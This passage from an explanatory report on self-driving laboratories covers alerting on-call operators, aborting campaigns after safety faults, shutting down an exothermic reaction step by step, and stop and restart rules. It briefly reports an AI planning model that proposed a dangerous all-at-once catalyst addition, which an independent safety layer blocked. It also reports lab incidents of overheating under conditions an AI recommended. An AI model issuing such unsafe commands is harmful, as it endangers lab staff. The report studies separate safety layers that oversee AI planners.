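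A laboratory could relax the rule for such cases and accept the old certificate if the software's record of the remaining volumes is complete and a door sensor shows that nobody has opened the enclosure. A camera could confirm that each vial is still in its place. These checks may miss a problem after a crash during a transfer, when some of the liquid may be in the needle and the recorded volume may be wrong. A laboratory could reasonably accept the old certificate after a restart between runs but require a new one after a restart in the middle of a run.

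### Repairing the laboratory from home

Certification requires someone to inspect the vials in person, but people can handle some other faults remotely. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials from powders. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, the work stops. A graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

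The A-Lab halts before it alerts anyone, so if a student sleeps through the message, the loss is mostly robot time. Messages are much easier to sleep through than phone calls. A student who logs in remotely may be able to clear a software error or move a robot away from a jammed rack, but refilling a container requires someone in the lab.

A remote-controlled arm lets an operator do more from home. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The operator watches through a camera on the arm's wrist and moves the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed, pulled and twisted in every direction.

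Six people with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts to fix three staged faults. In one, the operator had to finish moving a vial after a robot had stopped halfway. In another, the operator had to find a missing vial holder and put it back. In the hardest, the operator had to tilt the arm, pick up a fallen vial and place it in its holder. An attempt failed if the arm hit something, stopped because of excessive force, stretched too far or left its permitted area.

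Wu and colleagues compared two ways of using the mouse. The success rate was 70.5% when the central knob controlled all movements and 80.4% when separate keys controlled two of the three rotations. The separate keys helped most with the fallen vial. They also raised success from 71% to 86% in the interrupted move, where a slight twist of the wrist can wedge the vial in its holder. Successful repairs were 25.6 seconds faster on average with the separate keys.

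The time saving is fairly convincing for such a small group, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 37 seconds. The evidence for a difference in success is weaker, because with about 43 attempts per method, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even with the better method, one repair in five failed, and a failed repair in a real laboratory can break a vial or damage an instrument.

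Practice greatly improved the success rate in a second experiment. Eight people steered the arm around obstacles until a marker in the camera view lined up with one on the bench. More than half of their first two attempts failed, mostly because the arm overextended or reached a position where it could no longer move properly. By the sixth attempt, everyone succeeded. The team then demonstrated a path to follow, and successful attempts took about 40 seconds on average, compared with 77 before. But the demonstrations always came after the practice, so practice may explain much of the increase in speed.

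Operators should therefore practise remote repair before they have to do it during a real fault at night. Half an hour of practice on empty vials would probably raise the success rate more than a better controller would.

The experiments cannot show what share of real faults still requires a person at the bench, because the team chose faults that an arm could fix. The fallen vial was meant to represent faults such as a broken gripper, but the operator needed a working gripper to pick it up. In a separate demonstration, an operator used the arm to clean up a simulated spill, tidy glassware and throw away sharp waste without anyone entering the workspace. This is encouraging for spills, but a success rate cannot be estimated from one demonstration.

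A remote arm could perhaps hold a camera close enough to the silent pump to look for liquid. Freeing a seized plunger, drying the electronics or replacing a cable behind the instrument would almost certainly need a person. So would any fault in the arm itself, unless a second arm is within reach.

### Supervising without being in the loop

People can also supervise a laboratory without making it wait. *Driving school for self-driving labs* (Snapp and Brown, 2023) draws on more than 25,000 experiments over two years on the BEAR, a Boston University platform that tests the mechanical properties of 3D-printed structures. The BEAR keeps choosing and running experiments while the researchers check its progress and change its settings whenever it suits them.

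Snapp and Brown liken this to driving a car, with six controls and four gauges. The controls are the range of conditions to search, the measure of success, the surrogate model, the acquisition function, the method of finding that function's maximum, and the choice of data for the model. The gauges are plots that the operator checks from time to time:

- Results against each condition separately. If the best results lie at the edge of the permitted range, the range may be too narrow.
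- Predicted against measured results. If they barely agree, the model needs attention and the optimiser should explore more before it refines anything.
- Results against their distance from the newest experiment, which reveals whether the optimiser is exploring new territory or staying close to known results.
- The whole spread of results on two measures, such as toughness and stiffness, which helps the researcher judge whether the measure of success is the right one.

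Under this arrangement, nobody gets a call at night, and checking the plots two days later does not delay the campaign. It suits decisions that improve a campaign gradually. It is no use for responding to a leak, and Snapp and Brown do not propose it for that.

Looking at the plots every day may still help with faults indirectly, because an operator who does so knows what the campaign normally does and can make more sense of an alert. Snapp and Brown note that researchers rarely get any training in running self-driving laboratories. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that practice helps with remote repair, where most people failed at first but improved within six attempts.

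### Too many alarms

The rules so far rely on a person reading each alert and responding well. Chemical plants have much more experience with alerting operators than laboratories do. The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a response (Control Engineering, *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*). The international standard IEC 62682 builds on ISA-18.2. Siemens (2021) concludes that if the operator doesn't need to respond, there should be no alarm.

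Plants also have guidance on how many alarms a person can manage. Emerson, a supplier of control systems, lists a target of one or two alarms per operator every ten minutes, with action needed above three. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Operators can keep up with ten in ten minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. In practice, rates above a thousand a day are common, according to the magazine's *Facts at your Fingertips*.

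A blowout at an Oklahoma gas well killed five workers in 2018. The US Chemical Safety Board cited poor alarm management as a contributing factor, according to exida, a safety consultancy.

These limits do not transfer directly to a laboratory, because they apply to trained people who are awake in front of a control panel. Much of the published advice also comes from companies that sell alarm systems. Emerson's target is fewer than 288 alarms per operator per day, or about 2,000 a week. The detector in the earlier example would easily meet that target, at about 1/400 of the limit, even though it woke the operator five times a week.

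Its operator would disagree, because each of those alarms could interrupt a night's sleep and about 97% of them were false. For an on-call operator, the share of calls worth answering is a better measure than the alarm rate. The process industry's definition of an alarm is more useful than its numbers, because the definition gives a laboratory a reason to remove every call that leads to no action.

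Alarm floods can still happen in a laboratory when one fault has many effects. A lost network connection could trigger a message from every device and from every program waiting for a device. An operator could easily miss a leak alarm among twenty connection errors. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* warns that operators in a flood cannot pick out the important alarms from the duplicates.

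### Losing track when the automation works well

When a system rarely needs help, its operators may be poorly prepared to give it. Drawing on examples from control rooms and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the tasks the designer could not automate, while taking away the practice they need to do them. People who rarely control a process lose their skill at it, and hardly anyone can keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where nothing happens. She also noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

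An on-call chemist does not have that half hour. If the chemist needs fifteen minutes to understand what the process is doing but must decide within five minutes of an alert, the decision will be a guess. This is another reason for the system to make the apparatus safe before calling.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported experimental evidence of inattention. Volunteers did several tasks in a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. Those whose system was consistently reliable noticed fewer of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring the system was their only task.

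The volunteers did badly when they had other things to do, and self-driving laboratories exist partly to free researchers for other things. The experiment tested whether people notice a fault without an alarm, so it is less relevant to an operator who gets a phone alert. It applies most directly to silent errors, such as a wrong record of a plunger's position, which nobody is likely to notice while the campaign seems to be going well. The finding is a good reason for a laboratory not to count an operator keeping an eye on the campaign as a protection.

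### Approval by habit

An operator may also answer every alert without thinking about it. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96% of drug-safety alerts in hospital prescribing software. Many of those overrides were correct because the alerts did not matter for the patient, but after hundreds of harmless alerts, people get into the habit of assuming the next one is safe to dismiss.

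Something similar may have happened in the July campaign. Before R0068, the operator had ordered repeats after two sets of failed analyses, and both times had eventually got a valid result. The second set took two repeats. Óptima had advised against the last one, which gave a yield of 45.1%. By then, the operator had reason to expect that enough repeats would produce a valid result.

R0068, the overnight crash, looked different because it had returned no data. Óptima recommended checking the logs and the spectrum before trying again, but the operator allowed up to three retries. The published transcript shows no check of the logs before the operator allowed the retries, though it leaves out some of the exchanges.

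This is one case, and the operator may have had reasons that the transcript omits, but it shows how a sensible decision can turn into a policy. The first repeat was a judgement about one peak. By R0068, the operator was authorising three retries for a kind of failure that nobody had diagnosed.

Asking for approval more often would make this worse. Setty and colleagues point out that no person can inspect every well of an automated experiment at scale. An operator who has to approve each of 25 runs will look closely at the first few and then approve most of the rest without checking. Approval is a better check when the system requests it rarely and includes one piece of evidence that the operator has to look at, such as the spectrum next to a normal one.

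### Fewer calls, a second contact and a safe default

Laboratories can greatly reduce alarm overload by alerting operators less often. One fault should produce one alert, with the related errors listed underneath. Óptima's operator asked for a similar change in July. The monitoring program would still check the robot every two to five minutes but report only important changes, completed experiments and a sign of life every 30 to 60 minutes. The operator expected this to cut hundreds of routine lines a day to between 20 and 80. The aim was to save space in the language model's working memory, but shorter logs also help a person reading them.

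Somebody should also review the calls every month. The US National Institutes of Health's *Alarm Management* (2022) recommends using alarm reports to find nuisance alarms, the ones that don't meet the definition of an alarm. In a laboratory with five calls a week, that means reading about twenty entries and checking whether anyone acted on each one.

An operator may fail to answer even when calls are few. According to a white paper published by Digital Refining, a plant that counts an operator's response as a layer of protection must account for the chance that the operator fails to respond, and some plants assume unrealistic values for that chance. A laboratory can measure part of it with unannounced test calls. The estimate will be rough, since 14 answers out of 20 calls are compatible with a true answer rate from about 46 to 88%.

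A second contact makes it more likely that someone will answer in time. Suppose each person answers within ten minutes 70% of the time. If their absences are independent, the chance that at least one of them answers is 1 − 0.3² = 91%. The earlier example had a real hazard alarm roughly every six weeks, or eight or nine a year. Adding a second contact would reduce the number that nobody answers in time from two or three a year to fewer than one.

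However, two people in the same group may be unavailable at the same time because both are asleep or at the same conference. A colleague in a time zone six hours away, as in the July campaign, is awake for part of the local night but can't visit the laboratory. The second contact for a possible leak should be somebody who can get to the laboratory, even if that person knows nothing about the chemistry.

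Some calls will still go unanswered, so the system needs a default that is safe without a reply. In RoBridge, a setup form that times out changes nothing and never counts as approved. Doing nothing isn't necessarily safe after a device fault, because a heater could stay on. The default then has to be an action that the software can complete by itself, preferably before it calls the operator.

A good default also makes many calls to the operator unnecessary. If the apparatus is safe, the samples will keep and the only loss is robot time, the operator can read the message in the morning. The laboratory may still wake someone to maintain throughput when an expensive instrument has a long queue. Someone still has to check the silent pump in person, because cutting the power removes the lamp and heater as sources of ignition but doesn't stop a cracked syringe from dripping.

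## Halting the campaign after a safety-class fault

Suppose the technician arrives at 8 a.m. and finds acetonitrile under the syringe pump. The software switched off the lamp, heater and pumps six hours earlier, so the immediate danger is small. Replacing the syringe takes half an hour. Someone then has to decide whether the robot may continue with the remaining 60 runs in the campaign.

Switching off the power made the current run safe. The argument for a campaign abort is about the other 60.

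### Why one fault can end a campaign

Before a campaign runs unattended, somebody has to judge that it is safe to leave, based on a hazard analysis that lists what could go wrong and what would prevent it. A safety-class fault usually means that the list was incomplete or that one of the protections failed. Either way, the remaining runs depend on an analysis that no longer holds.

If the safety analysis predicted a leak and a leak sensor stopped the pumps as intended, the fault is evidence that the analysis was sound. But if the staff expected one leak in several years and got one in the second week, they probably underestimated the risk.

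A single fault can greatly increase the estimated risk of another. Suppose staff are 90% confident in an analysis that puts the chance of a leak at 1 in 10,000 per run, and think the chance is 1 in 100 if the analysis is wrong. Before the campaign starts, the chance of at least one leak in 60 runs is about 5%. Then the first leak occurs in run 50. This is about 60 times more likely if the analysis is wrong than if it is right, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it is wrong rises from 10% to 87%. If nobody changes anything, the chance of another leak in the next 60 runs is now about 40%. If staff had started out 99% confident, that chance would still be about 18%.

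The cause of a fault can also affect later runs. Every run on RoboChem-Flex passes through the same pumps and tubing, so a damaged seal will probably leak again. Ending only the current run removes one slug from the machine but doesn't fix the seal.

The optimiser may also propose the same conditions again. A run that ends without a result adds no data to the surrogate model, so the predictions and uncertainties stay the same, and an optimiser that simply picks the conditions with the best score will pick the same ones. Recording a yield of zero would steer it away from them, but the zero would be false, and the optimiser would still have no information about the danger. If hot, concentrated mixtures give the best yields, its next proposal may well be close to the one that overheated.

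*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, defines six levels of autonomy, from manual control to full independence. After a safety incident, the laboratory automatically drops to a lower level, and it can move up again only after people have found the root cause and verified the correction. Moving from constant human monitoring to unattended operation within fixed limits typically takes hundreds of operations without an incident. A campaign could therefore continue while somebody watches it, but one that runs overnight with nobody present would in effect be aborted.

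### The case against stopping everything

One objection to ending a campaign at every alarm is that most alarms are false. The detector from the earlier example raises an alarm in 3% of safe runs, so a campaign of 72 safe runs would have only an 11% chance of finishing under this rule. Each unnecessary stop also wastes the sample in progress and sometimes the prepared reagents.

Staff who lose campaigns to a strict shutdown rule have a reason to disable the sensors, as the Berlinguette Lab's experience suggests, and the rule can't protect anyone once the sensors are off.

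Stopping can also create a hazard. A robot arm may be holding an open vial, or a reaction may need cooling for another hour.

The laboratory can separate the decision to pause a campaign from the decision to abort it. This greatly weakens the objection about false alarms, which is convincing if the software aborts on every alarm. When an alarm sounds, the software puts the apparatus in its safe state and starts no new runs. If a person or an independent check then rules out the hazard, the campaign resumes, having lost one run and perhaps a night. If the hazard was real, or nobody can rule it out, the campaign ends. This decision can wait until somebody reaches the laboratory because the apparatus is already safe.

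An abort and a long pause both preserve the earlier results and the surrogate model, but after an abort somebody has to set up a new campaign, which is a natural moment to reconsider its limits. After a pause, an operator can continue the old plan with one tap on "resume", and may do so out of habit. The extra work of an abort does give staff an incentive to classify faults as less serious than they are, so the new setup should reuse everything that the fault has not called into question.

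### When a narrower stop is enough

A fault in one part of a laboratory doesn't always justify stopping the rest. Suppose two reactors stand in separate fume hoods, with separate pumps and reagents. A cracked syringe in one is no reason to stop the other, unless the other uses a syringe from the same batch.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, allows an emergency button to control only a predetermined section of the machinery. Under the European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, the stop controls of connected machines must also be able to stop all related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as a robot arm that goes on delivering vials to a stopped reactor.

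The laboratory can also exclude a region of conditions and continue the rest of the campaign. If a mixture overheated at 80 °C, the new limit might be 60 °C. Continuing is defensible if the staff know why the mixture overheated, can show that cooler runs release heat slowly enough, and enforce the limit outside the optimiser. Excluding only a small region around the failed conditions is not enough, because overheating depends on temperature and concentration together. A temperature limit also does not fix a leaking seal, which would still leak at 40 °C.

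People should define these narrower stops before the campaign starts, because an operator deciding at 2 a.m. who wants to save three days of work is likely to stop too little of the campaign. If the cause of the fault is unknown, nobody can tell which devices or conditions it affects, and the whole campaign should end.

### Bringing an exothermic reaction to a safe state

Stopping a campaign takes several steps, and doing them in the wrong order can make things worse. Suppose a robot slowly adds a reagent to half a litre of stirred acetonitrile at 40 °C while a cooling jacket removes heat. The reaction is exothermic, releasing 100 kilojoules per mole of reagent, and it takes about 0.9 kilojoules to warm the mixture by 1 °C. Acetonitrile boils at 82 °C.

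If somebody cuts all power, the dosing pump stops, but so do the cooling and the stirrer. The reagent already in the flask keeps reacting. Without cooling, the temperature rises by

Δ*T* = *nH* / *C*,

where *n* is the amount of unreacted reagent in moles, *H* the heat released per mole and *C* the heat needed to warm the mixture by one degree. With 0.1 moles left, the rise is 11 °C and the mixture reaches 51 °C, which is harmless here. With 0.6 moles left, there is enough heat for a rise of 67 °C. The solvent would boil first and could fill the hood with flammable vapour.

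To stay below 75 °C without cooling, the flask can contain at most 0.9 × (75 − 40) / 100, or about 0.3 moles of unreacted reagent. Below that amount, cutting all power is tolerable as far as the heat is concerned. Above it, the software has to keep some devices running:

| Order | Action | Reason | How the software can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop the dosing pump and close its valve | Every further drop adds heat | The reagent bottle's weight stays constant |
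| 2 | Turn off the heater, keep stirring and keep cooling | The reagent in the flask is still reacting | The stirrer turns and the jacket stays cold |
| 3 | Keep the ventilation on and turn off the lamp | Vapour may escape, and the lamp is hot | An airflow sensor gives a normal reading |
| 4 | If the temperature passes a preset limit, add a tested quench, a substance that stops the reaction | The cooling is not enough | The temperature falls |
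| 5 | Wait for the reaction to finish | Cooling can hide heat that the mixture is still releasing | The mixture settles at the jacket's temperature |
| 6 | Cut the power to the arm and pumps, and wait for a person | Nothing useful is left for them to do | The power relay is open |

The first three steps take seconds, and the software can call the operator as soon as they are done.

Maximum cooling isn't always best, because a very cold mixture reacts slowly, leaving reagent in the flask that can react later when the mixture warms up. A quench can also release heat, so the software should add one only if a chemist has tested it on that mixture.

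A stopped stirrer is a separate hazard. Without mixing, the reagent may collect in a layer where little of it reacts. When the stirrer starts again, the whole layer can react at once.

A power cut would stop the stirrer and cooling regardless of the table, so the laboratory needs a backup supply for them or a dosing rate that keeps the unreacted reagent below 0.3 moles. *Safe-SDL* recommends designs that stay within safe limits even if cooling fails completely. Small volumes make this much easier. A 650-microlitre slug on RoboChem-Flex contains about a thousandth as much liquid as this flask and loses heat quickly, so turning the heater and lamp off immediately is a sensible default there.

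### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, part of a robot-arm manual, summarises them. The last column applies them to an arm carrying an open vial.

| Category | What happens to the power | Likely effect on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately | The arm stops abruptly and may spill the liquid |
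| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and then loses power | The arm slows down smoothly before its power goes off |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The arm holds the vial where it is |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to a manual from the motor maker JVL that quotes the European version of the standard. A risk assessment determines which. Category 2 does not qualify, presumably because it leaves the motor powered, so the motor could still move if its controller failed.

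The exothermic reaction needs something close to a category 1 stop, with power available until the hazard is under control. The stop categories concern the power that moves a machine, so they don't specify what should happen to cooling. ISO notes that auxiliary equipment such as magnetic chucks or brakes may have to keep running during an emergency stop, and the same should apply to reactor cooling.

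ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering its effects. Someone who sees smoke shouldn't have to remember whether the button also stops the cooling, so the laboratory has to solve that problem when it wires the button.

ISO defines an emergency stop as a function started by a single human action and describes it as an addition to other protections. An unattended campaign also needs an automatic stop, because nobody is there to press the button.

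### Stop, abort and halt in Bluesky

Laboratory software has its own stop commands, whose names can be misleading. Bluesky, a program for running experiments, offers three ways to end one, according to its documentation from NSLS-II, a large X-ray facility in New York State.

"Stop" and "abort" both let the experiment carry out its clean-up steps, such as moving motors back to their starting positions, and both keep the data. They differ only in the label, which is "success" after a stop and "aborted" after an abort. "Halt" ends the experiment without any clean-up.

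If an operator responds to a leak with "stop", the software labels the interrupted run a success, and a program that selects data by that label may pass a false result to the campaign's optimiser.

All three commands could be wrong for the exothermic reaction. Clean-up steps written for a normal ending may switch off the stirrer or move an arm through a spill. A halt probably leaves the heater at its last setting, unless the heater has its own cut-off. The laboratory has to write its own steps for reaching the safe state and test them separately.

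On-screen emergency buttons need the same scrutiny. *Aborting safely*, the guide to a small experiment-control program, explains that the program's emergency button runs the same routine as its normal stop button, with only a different reason recorded. If the program's window freezes, the user has to kill the process, which does not put a reactor in a safe state.

### Latching, reset and restart

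If a cracked syringe leaks acetonitrile, the solvent evaporates, so a leak sensor that got wet at 2:06 may be dry by 3:30. If the software resumes when the sensor is dry, the pump starts again with the same cracked syringe. A latched stop prevents this because it stays in force until a person resets it, even if the leak signal clears.

Bluesky's automatic pauses do not latch, so a scan resumes on its own once the triggering condition clears. In one example from NSLS-II, the software pauses a scan when the beam current falls below 2 and resumes when it rises above 3, repeating the interrupted measurement. The gap between the two values keeps the scan from constantly stopping and starting. Automatic resumption works well here because a weak X-ray beam is not dangerous. NSLS-II also mentions a temperature above a limit as a possible trigger, and in that case whether to resume automatically depends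 on what overheated and why. A scan can resume after a sample drifts slightly out of range and recovers, but a reactor that has overheated for unknown reasons should not restart just because it has cooled down.

Bluesky also lets users mark an experiment as unable to resume, for example because the sample is melting. Any request to pause then becomes an abort. A chemistry laboratory could do the same for a reaction that changes during a pause.

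ISO requires an emergency stop to stay in force until someone deliberately resets it. No start command may work in the meantime, and the reset itself must not start the machine. Repair, reset and restart are therefore separate actions. For example, after a technician replaces a cracked syringe and releases the emergency-stop latch, the machine stays still until someone starts a new campaign.

The rules for automatic stops are less strict about restarting. A machine-safety clause that a user posted on an automation forum, *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, requires a stop triggered by a safeguard to last until it is safe to restart, but requires a manual reset only if the risk assessment calls for one. The European Union's regulation also lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this creates no hazard. PREVENT's robot, which drives on after an independent check finds no danger, seems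 to fit these rules. A confirmed safety-class fault, however, should always require a manual reset.

Some laboratory robots are easy to restart after an emergency stop. According to Agilent's *Emergency stops and pauses*, the user of a Bravo liquid handler removes any object blocking the robot's light curtain, clicks "Retry", and can usually resume the run where it left off. This is appropriate if a sleeve interrupted the light beam, but after a spill it would continue a run whose samples nobody has checked.

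The latch also has to survive a computer restart, so it can't be stored only in a program's memory, which is lost when an update reboots the machine. If the mains supply fails and returns 20 minutes later, the stirrer in the exothermic reaction could start by itself and mix the separated reagent. The European regulation requires that neither the loss nor the return of power, or of a network connection, leads to a hazardous situation, so a stirrer that has been off for several minutes should stay off until a chemist decides how to restart it.

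### What to establish before a new campaign

The technician should first find out which part broke and why. Replacing a cracked syringe solves the problem if it cracked from age, but if a blockage raised the pressure, the new syringe will crack too. A test with plain solvent at the highest planned pressure can help distinguish these cases.

When nobody can find the cause of the fault, ending all use of the platform would be excessive, but an unattended restart is hard to defend. The laboratory could add a leak sensor, lower the pressure limit and run the first experiments with somebody in the room. This is similar to *Safe-SDL*'s temporary drop to a lower level of autonomy.

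The chemist should check the samples next. The contents of a vial that waited six hours at room temperature may no longer match its label. If the contents are uncertain, the chemist should treat the vial as hazardous waste of unknown composition, because a robot that uses it as a fresh reagent could mix incompatible chemicals.

The fault may also have affected results from before the alarm. A syringe can leak slightly for many runs before it fails, and each of those runs gets a little less reagent than recorded. The staff should find the last run supported by an independent check, such as a weighed sample, and withhold later results from the optimiser until they have checked them. A simple test is to repeat an earlier run with a well-established yield. If the yield has dropped from 55% to 40%, other recent results are probably wrong too.

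Finally, someone has to sign off on the restart. RoBridge's certificate confirms which vials are in the machine, so a technician could complete it without knowing why the fault occurred. *Safe-SDL* divides responsibility among the scientists responsible for the research plan, the safety engineers who set the limits, and the suppliers and integrators of the hardware. Few university groups have that many people. A workable minimum is two signatures, one from the technician for the repair and one from a chemist for the planned conditions. At least one of the two should not be waiting for the results.

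### Why the protection should be separate from the planner

The software that plans experiments should not be the only thing that can stop them. It may crash, lose its connection, or contain the same mistake that caused the fault. If the planner lists a solvent's boiling point as 100 °C when it is 82 °C, it can set the heater to 90 °C, and its own safety check will pass. A simple interlock that cuts the heater at 75 °C doesn't depend on the planner's boiling point.

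On RoboChem-Flex, Möller and colleagues keep the record of the robot's safety state in RoBridge, outside the agent's control. *Safe-SDL* goes further and places the last layer of protection on dedicated hardware, which blocks unsafe commands from any program above it. The European regulation also prohibits a machine from changing safety settings, including while it learns, if the changes could create a hazard.

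Software separate from the planner is not always independent of it, because the two may share a thermometer, a computer, a power supply or an incomplete hazard analysis. A mechanical relief valve avoids most of these links because it opens under pressure even if every computer is off. It protects only against overpressure, so the laboratory needs other devices for leaks and collisions.

### Safe-SDL

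In *Safe-SDL*, people first define the conditions in which the laboratory may operate, such as permitted temperatures and chemical combinations. The software then handles each command from the planner as a transaction, a method borrowed from databases. It records the request, reserves the devices and reads their state. It then simulates the command and checks that the whole simulated run stays within the limits. If it does, the software carries out the command and checks that the apparatus has reached the intended state. If any check fails, the software aborts the transaction and, where it can, restores the earlier state.

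A laboratory cannot unmix two reagents the way a database can undo a transaction, so its most important checks are those made before a command runs.

During execution, *Safe-SDL* uses control barrier functions, which restrict how fast the apparatus may approach a limit. For a reactor with a maximum temperature *T*max, the rule can take the form

rate of heating ≤ γ(*T*max − *T*),

where *T* is the current temperature and γ determines how cautious the rule is. With a limit of 80 °C and γ = 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by 2 °C per minute at 60 °C but only by 0.5 °C per minute at 75 °C. If the planner requests faster heating, the controller applies the closest setting that obeys the rule.

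The method works only if the controller has enough influence over the temperature. Suppose the reaction warms the mixture by 5 °C per minute and full cooling can lower the temperature by only 3 °C per minute. Then no setting satisfies the rule, and the temperature reaches its limit even at full cooling. The laboratory therefore needs a second rule, which limits the unreacted reagent to 0.3 moles and applies before the reaction releases the heat.

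One example in *Safe-SDL* shows how the checks would work together. A planning model generates a command to add all of a catalyst at once, and the simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C. The software rejects the command and returns an instruction to add the catalyst more slowly. The model then generates a plan to add it drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* describes this as a documented intervention but does not report how many commands the checks examined, or how many harmless ones they rejected.

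The rest of the evaluation is also indirect, citing other researchers' benchmarks in which language models often fail to recognise laboratory hazards. Those results support the case for a separate safety layer, but they don't test whether this one works. *Safe-SDL* defines useful measures, including the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags and the time from detecting a hazard to acting on it, but gives no results for them. The paper's first version leaves data from real deployments to later versions.

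### A safe abort in an auditable laboratory

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a more detailed design. Its team comes from some of the same institutions as the *Safe-SDL* team and uses the same name for its safety component, so the paper is a further development of that work, not an independent endorsement.

Their monitor tracks how far the apparatus is from each limit. It divides each distance by a fixed scale, so that degrees, newtons and millimetres become comparable, and takes the smallest value as the overall margin. For example, a reactor at 74 °C with a limit of 80 °C and a scale of 10 °C has a margin of 0.6. A robot arm that is 30 millimetres from a glass vial and must stay at least 20 millimetres away, with a scale of 20 millimetres, has a margin of 0.5. The overall margin is therefore 0.5. Because the monitor uses the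 minimum, a large margin in one place cannot offset a dangerously small one elsewhere.

If the margin falls below a threshold, or a safety reading is missing or too old, the software blocks all pending commands and puts the apparatus in a configured safe condition. It then attempts a recovery if the device supports one, records the decision and ends the task with a "SafeAbort". The monitor also runs while the laboratory waits for a reaction or for something to cool, because a mixture can overheat even when the planner sends no commands for an hour.

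Zhang and colleagues also make each device declare which of its operations are irreversible. The software can then require higher approval for those operations or prohibit automatic retries. This is a clear improvement on a general promise to roll back.

A SafeAbort ends one task, which runs from submission to completion, but the published procedure does not cancel the rest of the campaign. A laboratory that wants a campaign abort would have to add a rule that blocks every later task until a person signs off.

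Nobody has yet shown that the safe abort works. Zhang and colleagues have built the basic software for controlling devices and recording commands, but they say hardware tests and safety statistics are still pending. They also say that hazards outside the formal limits, such as unknown reactions, need other controls.

### Testing an abort rule

A laboratory can test its halting rule by creating faults on purpose. Zhang and colleagues plan to do this with misplaced labware, slipping grippers, stuck caps, communication timeouts and excessive temperatures. They would measure how often the system breaks a safety limit, how many hazardous actions it intercepts, how many normal actions it blocks and how long it takes to reach a safe state. They allow tests without the software safeguard only in simulation or in a setup that has passed a risk assessment and still has its physical interlocks.

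Most laboratories could start with water in place of the reagents and a few simple faults:

| Staged fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Unplug the reactor's thermometer while the heater is on | The heater turns off within the time limit |
| Wet the leak sensor, then dry it | The pumps stop, and stay off after the sensor dries |
| Kill the planning program during a run | The protective layer still brings the apparatus to its safe state |
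| Switch the mains power off and on again | Nothing hazardous starts by itself |
| Submit a new run while the stop is in force | The system rejects the run |
| Reset the stop | Nothing moves |

The slowest shutdown matters more than the average. The heater in the earlier example could reach its limit in four minutes. If nine shutdowns take 30 seconds and one takes six minutes, the average is about one minute, but the slowest takes longer than the four minutes available.

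If 20 tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 successes with no failures, the upper limit is about 5%. These limits apply only to the faults that the staff thought of. A colleague who did not write the rule should choose some of the tests, because people tend to test the cases their own rules already cover. The staff should also repeat the tests after every change to the software or wiring.

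To learn how often a new rule will stop a healthy campaign, which staged faults don't show, the laboratory can run the rule in the background for a few weeks with all existing protections still active. The software records when the rule would have ended a campaign but does not act on it. The staff then check each case and can correct an oversensitive limit before it ends a healthy campaign.

### Accidents and near misses

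Nobody appears to have published a detailed account of an individual accident in a self-driving laboratory. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* discusses potential accidents, from near misses to catastrophic failures. *Safe-SDL* says laboratories have reported incidents including overheating under conditions recommended by an AI system, robot collisions and the mixing of incompatible chemicals. It doesn't name the laboratories or give dates or consequences, so readers cannot check how serious the incidents were.

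The most specific case in *Safe-SDL* is a scientific failure in which an AI-directed synthesis made both the intended product and a by-product of the same mass. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish them, so the system continued with the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The laboratory then added NMR measurements. No one was hurt, but the same kind of mistake could have been dangerous with more reactive chemicals.

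In 2021, three of the many robots at a warehouse of the online grocer Ocado in south-east London collided and started a fire. About 100 firefighters attended, according to news reports collected by the AI Incident Database. A laboratory usually has far fewer robots, but it may have solvents next to them.

The lack of published accidents is only weak evidence that these laboratories are safe, because few of them exist and research groups have little reason to publicise a near miss. *Safe-SDL* recommends an international reporting system like the one in aviation. Until one exists, the case for aborting a campaign has to rest mainly on how faults and optimisers work, because there is no accident record from which to calculate the benefit of aborting.

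### Stop functions in EU law

According to GIS Inspection's *Machinery Safety Standard and Regulation (EU)* (2025), the EU's Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory in January 2027. It requires a stop control that takes priority over the start controls and, on most machines, an emergency stop. It exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories", and a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, lists the same exclusion. A platform built for years of use may not count as temporary, and the regulation treats a laboratory that builds machinery for its own use as the manufacturer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific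 research, but a laboratory that uses a general-purpose commercial model as its planner can't assume that this exemption applies.

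## Stopping because of the data

A campaign may need to stop even when every device is working and nobody is in danger. The measurements may be wrong, the optimiser may be using false results, or there may be little left to learn from the remaining runs. Continuing wastes runs and adds misleading data, but the operator can usually deal with it in the morning. These problems are hard to notice because often no alarm sounds.

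### The RAISE contact-angle campaign

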